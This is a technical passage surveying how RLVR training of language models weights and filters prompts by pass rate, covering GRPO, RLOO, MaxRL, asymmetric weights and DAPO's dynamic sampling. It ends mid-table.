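With $a = 5\%$ and $b = 0$, the gradient is only 5% smaller, which hardly matters. The errors are a larger problem on prompts the policy has mastered. At $p = 1$ the expected gradient is zero, but 34% of groups of eight contain at least one wrongly rejected answer and so look informative. If a group contains exactly one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, although it is as good as the other seven. These updates cancel out on average, but they add noise to every batch. Wrongly accepted answers have the same effect on impossible prompts, where 15% of groups look informative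 if $b = 2\%$.

Systematic grading errors don't cancel out. If a verifier accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2", the policy learns to write decimals. If the reference answer is wrong, a solvable prompt may appear impossible throughout training. These cases look the same in the reward logs as real differences in correctness, so someone has to read the answers. Groups of eight with only one rejected answer are a good place to start.

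### The dispute over "unlearnable" prompts

Estimation error matters most when researchers use pass rates to classify individual prompts. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, reported that many hard prompts do not improve even though the policy sometimes solves them. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

A prompt was considered hard if the initial policy solved it less than 10% of the time. A hard prompt was *unlearnable* if the policy solved it at least once during training but its final pass rate, estimated from 32 answers, was still below 10%. Each of three models was trained three times on mathematics, and a prompt counted as learnable or unlearnable only if it received the same label in all three runs.

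| Hard prompts | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct answer in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The percentages are shares of the hard prompts. The remaining 9% to 22% were learnable in some runs and unlearnable in others.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the unlearnable prompts simply had too few correct answers. They gave every prompt one correct and seven wrong answers per update, reusing stored correct answers when needed, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable prompts remained. It also remained with groups of 64 answers, after supervised finetuning on correct solutions, with looser clipping and without the KL penalty.

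Chen and colleagues then compared the gradients from correct answers to different prompts. Those from unlearnable prompts were much less similar to the rest. GPT-5-mini also rated the reasoning in correct answers to unlearnable prompts lower, and one such answer reached the correct volume of a solid through a mistaken calculation. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models represent these problems poorly. They described their definition of unlearnable prompts as a working tool and acknowledged that some prompts would fall near the boundary.

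Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, reexamined the claim with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1,023 MATH prompts, groups of eight and five training runs with different random seeds. The average reward on unlearnable prompts rose by 0.042 per 100 steps (95% interval 0.026 to 0.059), compared with 0.112 for learnable prompts and 0.380 for easy ones. A prompt can improve at this rate and still meet the original definition of unlearnable, for example by going from 2% to 6%.

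The list of unlearnable prompts was much less stable than the difference in learning speed. Chakma and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each prompt and found 292 prompts with an estimated pass rate of at most 10%. The original rule, which drops a prompt if any run never answers it correctly, left 74 of the 292. Dropping a prompt only if all five runs fail left 228. Lists based on a single run had 145 to 150 prompts. Of the 218 prompts the original rule removed for lack of reward, the model solved 116 at least once in a later evaluation with 128 attempts.

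The rule has such a large effect because each additional run is another chance to exclude a prompt. Suppose a training run generates 96 answers to a prompt with a constant pass rate of 1%. The run has a 38% chance of producing no correct answer. Across five runs, the chance that this happens at least once is 91%, while the chance that it happens every time is below 1%. Adding runs also makes it harder for a prompt near the 10% threshold to count as hard in every run. With enough runs, the original rule would leave almost no prompts.

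Chakma and colleagues measured agreement between two lists of prompts by dividing the number of prompts on both lists by the number on either. With 32 answers per prompt, lists from different training runs had an agreement of 0.751. Lists from two evaluations of the same trained model had an agreement of 0.798, so sampling noise alone produced about 81% as much disagreement as there was between different runs.

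They also calculated how many answers a reliable list would need. Let $q_N(p)$ be the probability that a prompt with pass rate $p$ has at most 10% correct answers out of $N$. Two independent evaluations both list it with probability $q_N^2$, and at least one lists it with probability $2q_N - q_N^2$. Averaging over the estimated distribution of pass rates gives the predicted agreement:

$$J_N = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q_N(p)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[2q_N(p) - q_N(p)^2]}.$$

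| Answers per prompt | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The team predicted the agreement for 40 and 64 answers before measuring it. The measured values, 0.85 and 0.87, were slightly higher than predicted but within the stated intervals. The last two rows are extrapolations beyond the 128 answers used to fit the model. All these numbers depend on how many prompts have pass rates near the threshold, so another model or dataset would need a different budget.

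More answers can slightly reduce agreement. Predicted agreement is 0.74 with 10 answers and 0.72 with 19, because a 10% threshold allows at most one correct answer in both cases. Agreement also depends on how the answers are used. A single estimate from 128 answers gave 0.88, while requiring a prompt to pass the threshold in each of four blocks of 32 gave 0.79.

The gradient evidence weakened but did not disappear when the comparison used the same number of correct answers for every prompt. In a sample of 200 answers per prompt, the median number of correct answers was 8 for unlearnable prompts and 65 for easy ones. The gradients for unlearnable prompts were therefore noisier, which makes them look less alike. Gradients from easy prompts were originally 2.33 times as similar to one another as those from unlearnable prompts, but the ratio fell to 1.54 with 11 correct answers used for every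 prompt. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had enough correct answers for this comparison, so the lower ratio may not hold for the rest.

A shortage of informative groups doesn't fully explain the slow learning either. Unlearnable prompts had informative groups in 2.14 steps per run on average, 68% of the 3.13 for learnable prompts, but improved only 38% as fast. Of the 156 prompts in this analysis, 35 had at least as many informative steps as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

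Only part of the original claim still holds, which is that some hard prompts improve much more slowly than others, for unclear reasons. The reanalysis tested only the smallest of the three models and limited answers to 1,024 tokens in training, compared with 5,120 in the original. Raising the limit only for evaluation changed the list no more than repeating the evaluation did, but the team did not repeat the training with longer answers.

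Unreliable labels do not necessarily make training much worse. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of the difficulty rule, one that removed about 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed about 28%. Accuracy on new problems differed by less than one percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

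## Which pass rates should carry the most weight

A common recommendation is to concentrate training on prompts that the policy solves about half the time. The argument is that reward spread peaks at a pass rate of 50%, that a wider spread produces a larger expected update and therefore more improvement, and that this improvement carries over to new prompts. The first claim is simple arithmetic, since $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, but the other two hold only under certain conditions. The argument also does not account for the possibility that solving a new problem is worth more than solving a familiar one more reliably.

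### Learnability as a score

Many researchers score prompts by $p(1-p)$, which they call *learnability*. *LearnAlign* (2025) traces the score to earlier work on reinforcement learning and explains it intuitively: $p$ measures how often the policy produces a correct answer to learn from, $1-p$ measures the remaining room for improvement, and training needs both. Training for *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), a small reasoning model, used a related rule that gives a prompt less weight the further its measured pass rate is from 50%.

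Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, connect the score to improvement. A small step along the gradient, with learning rate $\eta$, raises the pass rate by about $\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta\, p\|^2$. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the gradient,

$$\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta\, p\|^2 \;\le\; \eta\; p(1-p)\; \mathbb{E}\,\|s(y)\|^2,$$

where $s(y)$ is the score vector of an answer. *Prompt replay* (2026) uses the same reasoning to conclude that the best prompts have a pass rate of 50%. But this is only an upper bound. A prompt with low learnability can't contribute much, but one with high learnability may not contribute much either.

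For right-or-wrong rewards, the improvement from a step on a prompt with pass rate $p$ is $\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\,\|m_+ - m_-\|^2$, where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average score vectors of correct and wrong answers. If $m_+ - m_-$ had the same length for every prompt, a step on a prompt with a 5% pass rate would bring only 3.6% as much improvement as a step on one with a 50% pass rate. In the earlier example of an answer that needs 100 independent steps, rare successes have longer score vectors, so the prompt with a 5% pass rate brings 18% as much improvement as the one with a 50% pass rate.

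*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) justifies the score differently. It measures the KL divergence between the initial policy and the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and it gives $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$ as a lower bound. This bound peaks at 50%, but it is wrong there. The paper's own formula for the two policies gives a divergence of

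$$\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is 4.3 at a pass rate of 50%, below the supposed minimum of 12.5. It peaks at about 6.7, near a pass rate of 10%. Reward variance approximates the divergence well only when the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, this argument favors hard prompts.

### Noise and the cost of rollouts

Sampling noise is a better reason to prefer prompts with medium pass rates. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate deteriorates near pass rates of 0% and 100%. Averaging over more rollouts still reduces the noise there, so the paper goes too far in concluding that additional sampling is meaningless. It is inefficient, however, because in so many of the groups every rollout gets the same reward.

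Foster and colleagues tested learnability by sampling eight answers per prompt for four times as many prompts as they needed, then training on the prompts with the highest learnability. With PPO on MATH, final accuracy rose from 19.1% to 21.8%, and training reached the baseline's best accuracy in 2.5 times fewer steps. With GRPO on a larger set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 37.1%, and training matched the baseline's best in 1.5 times fewer steps.

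The selection roughly quadrupled the number of rollouts per step in these runs, so the GRPO run needed about 2.7 times as many rollouts to match the baseline. The PPO run still saved time, because generation took only 20 of the 220 seconds in an ordinary step. The selection also removed zero-variance groups, so these results don't show that a pass rate of 50% is better than one of 20%.

### Whether the gains carry over

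Two other experiments that seem to favor medium prompts have the same problem. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) compared target pass rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number. The 50% target worked best, but the other two also produced fewer informative groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that training on medium problems beat training on the full dataset by 0.5 to 1.0 points in three settings, while training on hard problems lost 1.1 to 11.2 points. Its hard problems were ones the model did not solve in the initial attempts, so the result provides little evidence about problems with a low but measurable pass rate.

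*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Training on the hardest 10% of examples for 1,000 steps improved test accuracy more than training on medium, random or easy subsets of the same size. This is probably because the policy masters the medium prompts during training, so they stop producing updates, while the hard ones become medium. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) found a limit to this effect. In all three of its training runs, moving from medium to moderately harder prompts improved performance, but moving to still harder ones reduced it.

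Raising the pass rate on one prompt can also lower it on another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a toy example in which easy and hard prompts look alike to the model but need opposite answers. Raising the pass rate on the hard prompts lowers it on the easy ones, so giving hard prompts extra weight can reduce the average pass rate. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models the policy as a mixture of strategies shared across prompts and proves that, once the strategies have specialized, every update that raises the average pass rate lowers the success rate on some prompt. Both results come from simplified models, so they show that such conflicts are possible but not how common they are in real training.

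### Every algorithm already weights prompts

How much weight a prompt should get also depends on the goal. Raising one prompt's pass rate from 5% to 15% improves the average pass rate as much as raising another's from 50% to 60%. But if a user can draw 16 answers and check them, the first change raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 56% to 93%, while the second has almost no effect because the chance was already near 100%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts *pass@k*, so pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate.

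An algorithm's advantage formula already implies a choice between such goals. If training maximizes the average of some increasing function $F(p)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F(p) = F'(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p,$$

so $F'(p)$ is the weight on the gradient of the pass rate. Three algorithms, with large groups, give three different weights:

- RLOO's expected update is $\nabla_\theta\, p$ itself. Its weight is 1 and its objective is $p$.
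- GRPO divides by the reward spread, so its weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.
- *Rejection sampling* trains only on the correct answers and averages their score vectors, which gives $m_+$. Since $\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,m_+$, its update is $\nabla_\theta\, p / p$. The weight is $1/p$ and the objective is $\log p$.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the weight on $\nabla_\theta\, p$. The number in parentheses is that weight times $p(1-p)$, which is the factor in front of $m_+ - m_-$.

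| Method | Objective | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | $p$ | 1 (0.048) | 1 (0.25) | 1 (0.048) |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.59 (0.218) | 2 (0.5) | 4.59 (0.218) |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 20 (0.95) | 2 (0.5) | 1.05 (0.05) |

Small groups weaken the emphasis on hard prompts. With eight rollouts, rejection sampling's weight at a pass rate of 5% is 6.7 instead of 20, because most groups contain no correct answer. Davis and Recht point out that sampling until a fixed number of correct answers appears targets $\log p$ exactly, but this takes many rollouts on hard prompts.

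Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate. On a single prompt they all have the same maximum, and a model that could solve every prompt would maximize all of them. The choice matters during training, and when a model can't solve every prompt. Davis and Recht compare it to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better one varies by task.

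Sampling some prompts more often than others changes the objective too. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) measures pass rates on the scale $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, on which GRPO's objective is a straight line. If the sampling weights follow a bell curve on this scale, centered on a 50% pass rate, the objective becomes approximately the number of prompts with a pass rate above 50%. That objective would suit a system that takes a majority vote over many answers, but it is a poor fit for one that needs a single success on a very hard problem.

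### The dispute over GRPO's difficulty bias

The table also shows why two seemingly contradictory descriptions of GRPO are both correct. Liu and colleagues object that it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, and its weight relative to the gradient of the pass rate is 2.3 times as large at 5% or 95% as at 50%. Others say that it concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty, and its factor in front of $m_+ - m_-$ is largest at 50%.

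Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards is a bias if the goal is to maximize the average pass rate, as in Dr. GRPO and RLOO, but not if the goal is to maximize the arcsine objective, which this division produces. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which leaves the relative weights of prompts unchanged.

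GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards has a modest practical effect at common group sizes. Bay and Yearick calculated the share of the gradient that would go to Big-Math problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90%. The division raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7% with very large groups, but in their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. GRPO brought the hardest quarter of simulated prompts to a 99% pass rate, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. However, GRPO's updates are at least twice as large at the same learning rate, which could explain part of the difference.

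Evidence from language models is mixed. Foster and colleagues report that several attempts to replicate DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior supervised finetuning, worked much better without the division. But in the maze and TinyZero experiments described below, GRPO did at least as well as RLOO. The extra weight on nearly solved prompts is the hardest part of GRPO's weighting to justify. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) proposes a family of weights that can favor hard prompts and stay bounded as the pass rate approaches 100%.

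*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) claims that group-relative methods underestimate the advantage of a correct answer when the pass rate is low. At a pass rate of 5%, the GRPO advantage of a correct answer would be 4.36 in a very large group, but it can't exceed 2.65 in a group of eight. The paper proves that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this underestimate. But its analysis covers only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Averaged over all groups, RLOO's update is still an unbiased estimate of the pass rate's gradient.

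### Asymmetric weights

In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested weights that favor hard prompts over easy ones. They multiplied Dr. GRPO's advantages by one of four functions of the group's measured pass rate.

| Name | Weight on $\nabla_\theta\, p$ | Factor in front of $m_+ - m_-$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-R | $1/p$ | $1-p$ |
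| Sqrt-R | $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$ | $\sqrt{1-p}$ |
| Plateau-R | $1/(2p(1-p))$ below 50%, GRPO's above | 1/2 below 50%, GRPO's above |
| Uniform-R | $1/(p(1-p))$ | 1 |

The first three are asymmetric, and they also differ from GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. In that case, Linear-R and Sqrt-R give each answer an advantage of −1, and Plateau-R gives −1/2, so the update makes all the sampled answers less likely.

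The largest gain came on TinyZero, a set of Countdown and multiplication problems. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model that initially solved about 2.5% of the problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The main text gives a batch size of 512 prompts, but the paper's list of settings gives 256. All methods reached about 0.74 in 150 to 200 steps. RLOO, GRPO and Uniform-R then leveled off, while the three asymmetric weightings rose to about 0.80. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar results. Many prompts still had low pass rates at step 220, which is probably why giving them extra weight helped.

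Uniform-R did not beat GRPO, even though it gives hard prompts at least as large a factor as Linear-R does, so extra weight on hard prompts was not enough by itself. Uniform-R also gives easy prompts the same factor.

Some of the gain came from groups in which every answer was wrong. When the team set Plateau-R's advantages to zero in those groups, training became less stable and final accuracy fell. A smaller learning rate restored stability but not accuracy, though the result was still better than GRPO's. Rejection sampling, which ignores wrong answers, also did much worse than Linear-R, which uses the same weight, $1/p$, but makes wrong answers less likely.

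The second experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 1.3% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. At first, most groups contained only wrong answers and would have dominated the asymmetric updates, so the team gave these groups zero advantage for the first 50 or 100 steps. With this change, Plateau-R did slightly better than GRPO.

Asymmetric weights made little difference for models that had already been through supervised finetuning. On MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 0.38 to between 0.53 and 0.56 under every weighting. Results were also similar across weightings for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and started at about 0.3. By step 90 of the MATH run, almost no prompts had a pass rate just above zero, so the choice of weights could have little effect.

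### The theory of optimal weights

Heckel and colleagues also asked which weight $w(p)$ raises the pass rate fastest. They treated one prompt in isolation, with unlimited rollouts and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Each update then adds $w(p)/\beta$ to the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In continuous time this becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,w(p).$$

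The time needed to go from $p_0$ to $p_*$ is therefore

$$T = \beta\int_{p_0}^{p_*}\frac{dp}{p(1-p)\,w(p)}.$$

A larger weight always shortens this time, so a fair comparison must limit the total weight. Here, the integral of $w$ from $p_0$ to $p_*$ must be at most 1. Under this limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the weight that minimizes the time is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as in GRPO.

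This calculation counts updates and not rollouts. When successes are rare, the number of rollouts needed to find one is about $1/p$. Multiplying the time spent at each pass rate by this cost changes the best weight to

$$w(p) \propto \frac{1}{p\sqrt{1-p}},$$

which is Sqrt-R. At low pass rates it behaves like Linear-R's $1/p$. From a starting pass rate of 3%, their formulas give Sqrt-R a total rollout cost about 25% lower than GRPO's. Counted in updates from a starting rate of 10%, GRPO is about 10% faster than Sqrt-R.

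The best weighting depends on which quantity the budget limits. If the budget limits the factor in front of $m_+ - m_-$ instead of $w$, the same calculation favors Uniform-R when counting updates and an even steeper weight than Sqrt-R when counting rollouts. The calculation therefore supports giving hard prompts more weight, but not any particular formula. The theory also can't explain why penalizing all-wrong groups helps on TinyZero, because such groups don't occur with unlimited rollouts and a nonzero pass rate.

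### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses $\log p$ as its target, because ordinary supervised training maximizes the log-probability of correct answers. The starting point is the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, so maximizing $\log p$ means improving a mixture of pass@1, pass@2 and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Keeping $T$ terms gives the weight

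$$w(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{T}(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

The method, MaxRL, averages the score vectors of the correct answers, so it divides by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. With $N$ rollouts, the expected result is exactly the gradient of the series cut off at $T = N$. Extra rollouts therefore bring the objective closer to $\log p$, where in RLOO they only reduce noise. The practical version also subtracts a baseline, which makes the advantage

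$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. A lone correct answer among eight gets an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. This is the same formula as Linear-R, except that MaxRL skips groups with no correct answer. Its developers found that skipping them worked better, contrary to the TinyZero result.

MaxRL's advantage was largest on randomly generated mazes, where a small model never trained on the same maze twice. With only four rollouts per prompt, MaxRL beat RLOO with 128, and with 16 it beat GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, where a 360-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same problems, GRPO and RLOO improved faster and peaked after about 10 passes through the data, so they were better choices for a short run. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

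The largest experiments used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. With many attempts per problem, MaxRL beat both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k as MaxRL. Needing fewer samples is useful only if there is a reliable way to pick out the correct answer.

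MaxRL still gives rarely solved prompts less weight than $\log p$ would. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), which adopts the method, explains that the expected update falls short of the gradient of $\log p$ by a fraction equal to the chance that a group contains no success. With 16 rollouts at a pass rate of 1%, the expected update is only 15% of that gradient. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this gap by giving hard prompts more rollouts. With the same total number of rollouts, models trained this way solved more maze and mathematics problems at least once in repeated attempts than models trained with MaxRL. *CurveRL* (2026) instead adapts the weights to the distribution of pass rates, which put more weight on hard prompts than MaxRL did on Qwen3-4B-Base.

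### Reducing the weight of easy prompts

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, that an informative group can miss rare kinds of correct answer. Suppose the policy solves a prompt half the time but uses one correct method in only 2% of its answers. The chance that a group is informative but lacks that method is 48% with two rollouts, 84% with eight, 52% with 32 and 8% with 128. Reinforcing the sampled correct answers can then make the missing method less likely, even as the pass rate rises.

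F-GRPO multiplies GRPO's advantages by $(1 - k/G)^\gamma$, where $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so hard prompts gain weight only relative to easy ones. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value chosen in seven of nine settings, a group with one correct answer in eight keeps 94% of its update, and a group with seven correct keeps 35%. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) lists the resulting factor for pass rate $p$ as $(1-p)^\gamma\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which for this $\gamma$ peaks at a pass rate of 33% instead of GRPO's 50%.

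The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Rollouts per prompt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

F-GRPO with eight rollouts matched the pass@256 of GRPO with 32, though its pass@1 was slightly lower. The untrained model already had a pass@256 of 70.5%, so F-GRPO mostly prevented a loss in that metric. Lowering the learning rate alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained over GRPO in pass@256, so much of that gain may come from smaller updates. It recovered only 0.5 of the 1.3 points gained in pass@1.

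The pattern held across three models and three algorithms, GRPO and two variants with different clipping rules. The multiplier raised pass@256 on mathematics in all nine combinations, by 3.9 points on average, and never lowered average pass@1. It also helped on mazes with only one accepted solution. These mazes have no alternative correct methods to lose, so the benefit must have come from shifting training between prompts. With the multiplier, pass@1 on the mazes was 74.4% to 93.6% across group sizes, compared with 65.6% to 75.8% for GRPO.

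## Filtering prompts after their answers have been scored

Instead of changing a group's weight, a trainer can leave the group out altogether. The word "filtering" covers three different operations:

- *Dropping* leaves zero-variance groups out of the loss, so the batch gets smaller.
- *Replacing* generates groups for further prompts until the batch is full of informative ones. This is dynamic sampling.
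- *Removing* takes a prompt out of the training set for good, usually because the policy has learned to solve it.

Dropping or replacing a group happens after the policy has generated it, so neither reduces the number of rollouts, and replacing increases it. Removing a prompt avoids the rollouts that later visits to it would have used.

### What dropping and replacing change

Suppose a batch has $B$ groups, of which $K$ are informative, and let $g_j$ be the reward part of the update from group $j$. Without filtering, the optimizer averages over all $B$ groups, although the zero-variance groups contribute nothing to the sum. Dropping them divides the same sum by $K$:

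$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\ \text{informative}} g_j \;=\; \frac{B}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} g_j.$$

The update keeps its direction and becomes $B/K$ times as long. In the earlier batch of 512 prompts with 253 informative groups, its length roughly doubles. The noise grows by the same factor, so the update is no more reliable than before. If $B/K$ stays constant, Adam largely cancels it, because Adam divides each gradient by the size of recent gradients.

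Dropping uninformative groups changes the balance between batches, since a batch with few informative groups now counts as much as one with many. It also gives the reward term more weight relative to any KL penalty or entropy bonus. Those terms act on every group, so their average stays about the same when some groups are dropped, while the average of the reward term grows.

Replacing the discarded groups adds new information. With 512 informative groups instead of 253, the variance of the average update falls by about half, but the expected direction stays the same as without filtering. If the trainer draws prompts independently, a prompt enters the filtered batch in proportion to its chance $q$ of producing an informative group. Its average update, given that the group is informative, is its ordinary average update divided by $q$, so the two factors of $q$ cancel.

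Dynamic sampling is therefore plain GRPO with a larger batch, whose size varies to keep the number of informative groups constant. It gives prompts of medium difficulty no more relative weight than GRPO does.

### The price of an informative group

If a group is informative with probability $q$, the trainer has to generate $1/q$ groups on average to get one. For right-or-wrong rewards this is

$$\frac{1}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

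The table gives the expected number of groups, with the number of rollouts in parentheses.

| Rollouts per group | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.9 (104) | 3.0 (24) | 1.8 (14) | 1.0 (8) |
| 16 | 6.7 (108) | 1.8 (29) | 1.2 (20) | 1.0 (16) |
| 64 | 2.1 (135) | 1.0 (66) | 1.0 (64) | 1.0 (64) |

At a pass rate of 1%, getting one informative group takes at least 100 rollouts on average, whatever the group size, because the policy produces about one correct answer per 100 rollouts.

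For a mixture of prompts, the expected number of groups sampled per informative group is one divided by the average $q$. In the 512-prompt batch the average is 49.4%, so filling the batch with informative groups takes about 1,037 groups, or 8,300 rollouts instead of 4,096. The number rises as the policy masters its prompts. In the mathematics run described earlier, where the zero-variance share rose from 54% to 62%, filtering would have required 2.2 groups per informative group at the start and 2.6 at the end. At the 80% seen in tool calling, it would require five.

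### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, made dynamic sampling widely known. The name stands for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, and the method is a version of GRPO with four changes. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate 16 answers to each with the current policy.
2. Score the answers and discard every group in which all or none are correct.
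3. Put the remaining groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, return to step 1 without changing the policy.
5. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and make 16 parameter updates.

The number of rollouts per step thus depends on how many groups fail the test. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes two settings that control this number in the NeMo RL training framework. A multiplier sets how many prompts each round of generation uses, relative to the number the batch needs. A cap limits the number of rounds, and training stops with an error if the batch is still not full after the last round. The framework discards any surplus informative groups and logs the rounds and the discarded rollouts.

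This rounding can waste a lot of compute. In the 512-prompt example with a multiplier of 1, two rounds yield about 506 informative groups, a few short of a full batch. The trainer will usually need a third round and then discard nearly 250 informative groups. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive approximation, which generates about 1.5 times as many rollouts as needed and discards the zero-variance groups. This fills the batch only if at least two thirds of the groups are informative. In the example, it would fill 74% of the batch.

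*DAPO*'s main evidence for dynamic sampling is a cumulative ablation. The team started from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, added one change at a time, and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + looser upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
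| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but the table doesn't isolate its effect. The team added it last, so the 8 points measure its effect on top of the other changes. The looser clipping limit, for example, keeps answers more varied, which affects how many groups are informative. If the team had added the changes in a different order, part of the gain might have appeared in another row. The run with dynamic sampling also generated more rollouts per step than the comparison run. The AIME has only 30 problems, so 8 points correspond to 2.4 of them, and repeated attempts don't remove the variation between training runs.

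A better-controlled test would compare dynamic sampling with plain GRPO, with GRPO's batch enlarged so that both generate the same number of rollouts. By the argument above, the two should behave almost identically if the learning rate is adjusted.

### Training steps, rollouts and hours

Papers on filtering often plot accuracy against training steps, which hides the extra rollouts that filtering requires. If filtering cuts the number of steps to a fraction $s$ and multiplies the rollouts per step by $m$, the total number of rollouts changes by a factor of $sm$. A method that needs half the steps but three times the rollouts per step generates 50% more rollouts in total.

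The DAPO team argue that the extra sampling does not necessarily slow training. In a synchronous system, every step waits for the longest answers, so additional short ones add little time. In their experiment, the model also converged in less time because it needed fewer steps.

This argument depends on idle hardware. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, the reasoning models wrote answers of 14,628 tokens on average, with a limit of about 32,000. If a processor waits for the longest answer before it starts a new batch, up to 54% of the generation capacity goes unused. The Olmo 3 system starts a new answer as soon as one finishes, which removes the idle time that extra rollouts could have filled.

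Generation was also the bottleneck in that system. A typical step took about 1,000 seconds, and the parameter update took 125 of them. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated answers and 8 ran the training, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting. Under these conditions, doubling the rollouts per step nearly doubles the step time.

With a fixed rollout budget, replacing filtered prompts means fewer but less noisy updates. In the experiments described earlier, Cheng and colleagues instead recommended using the fewest prompts per batch that keep training stable and using the rest of the budget for more updates. Replacement is easiest to justify when there would otherwise be too few informative groups to keep training stable.

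### Narrower pass-rate bands

A filter can also reject informative groups that have too many correct or too many wrong answers. Bae, Hong and colleagues tested this in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They accepted a group only if its share of correct answers fell within a given band, and kept generating until the batch was full.

Unlike dynamic sampling, such a filter changes the relative weight of prompts. It doesn't change the direction of a prompt's expected update, because the correct answers in a group with $k$ successes are still random draws from all the policy's correct answers. But the filter rarely accepts groups from prompts outside the band. The table shows how many groups of 16 the trainer must generate for each one it accepts.

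| Accepted share of correct answers | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.5$ |
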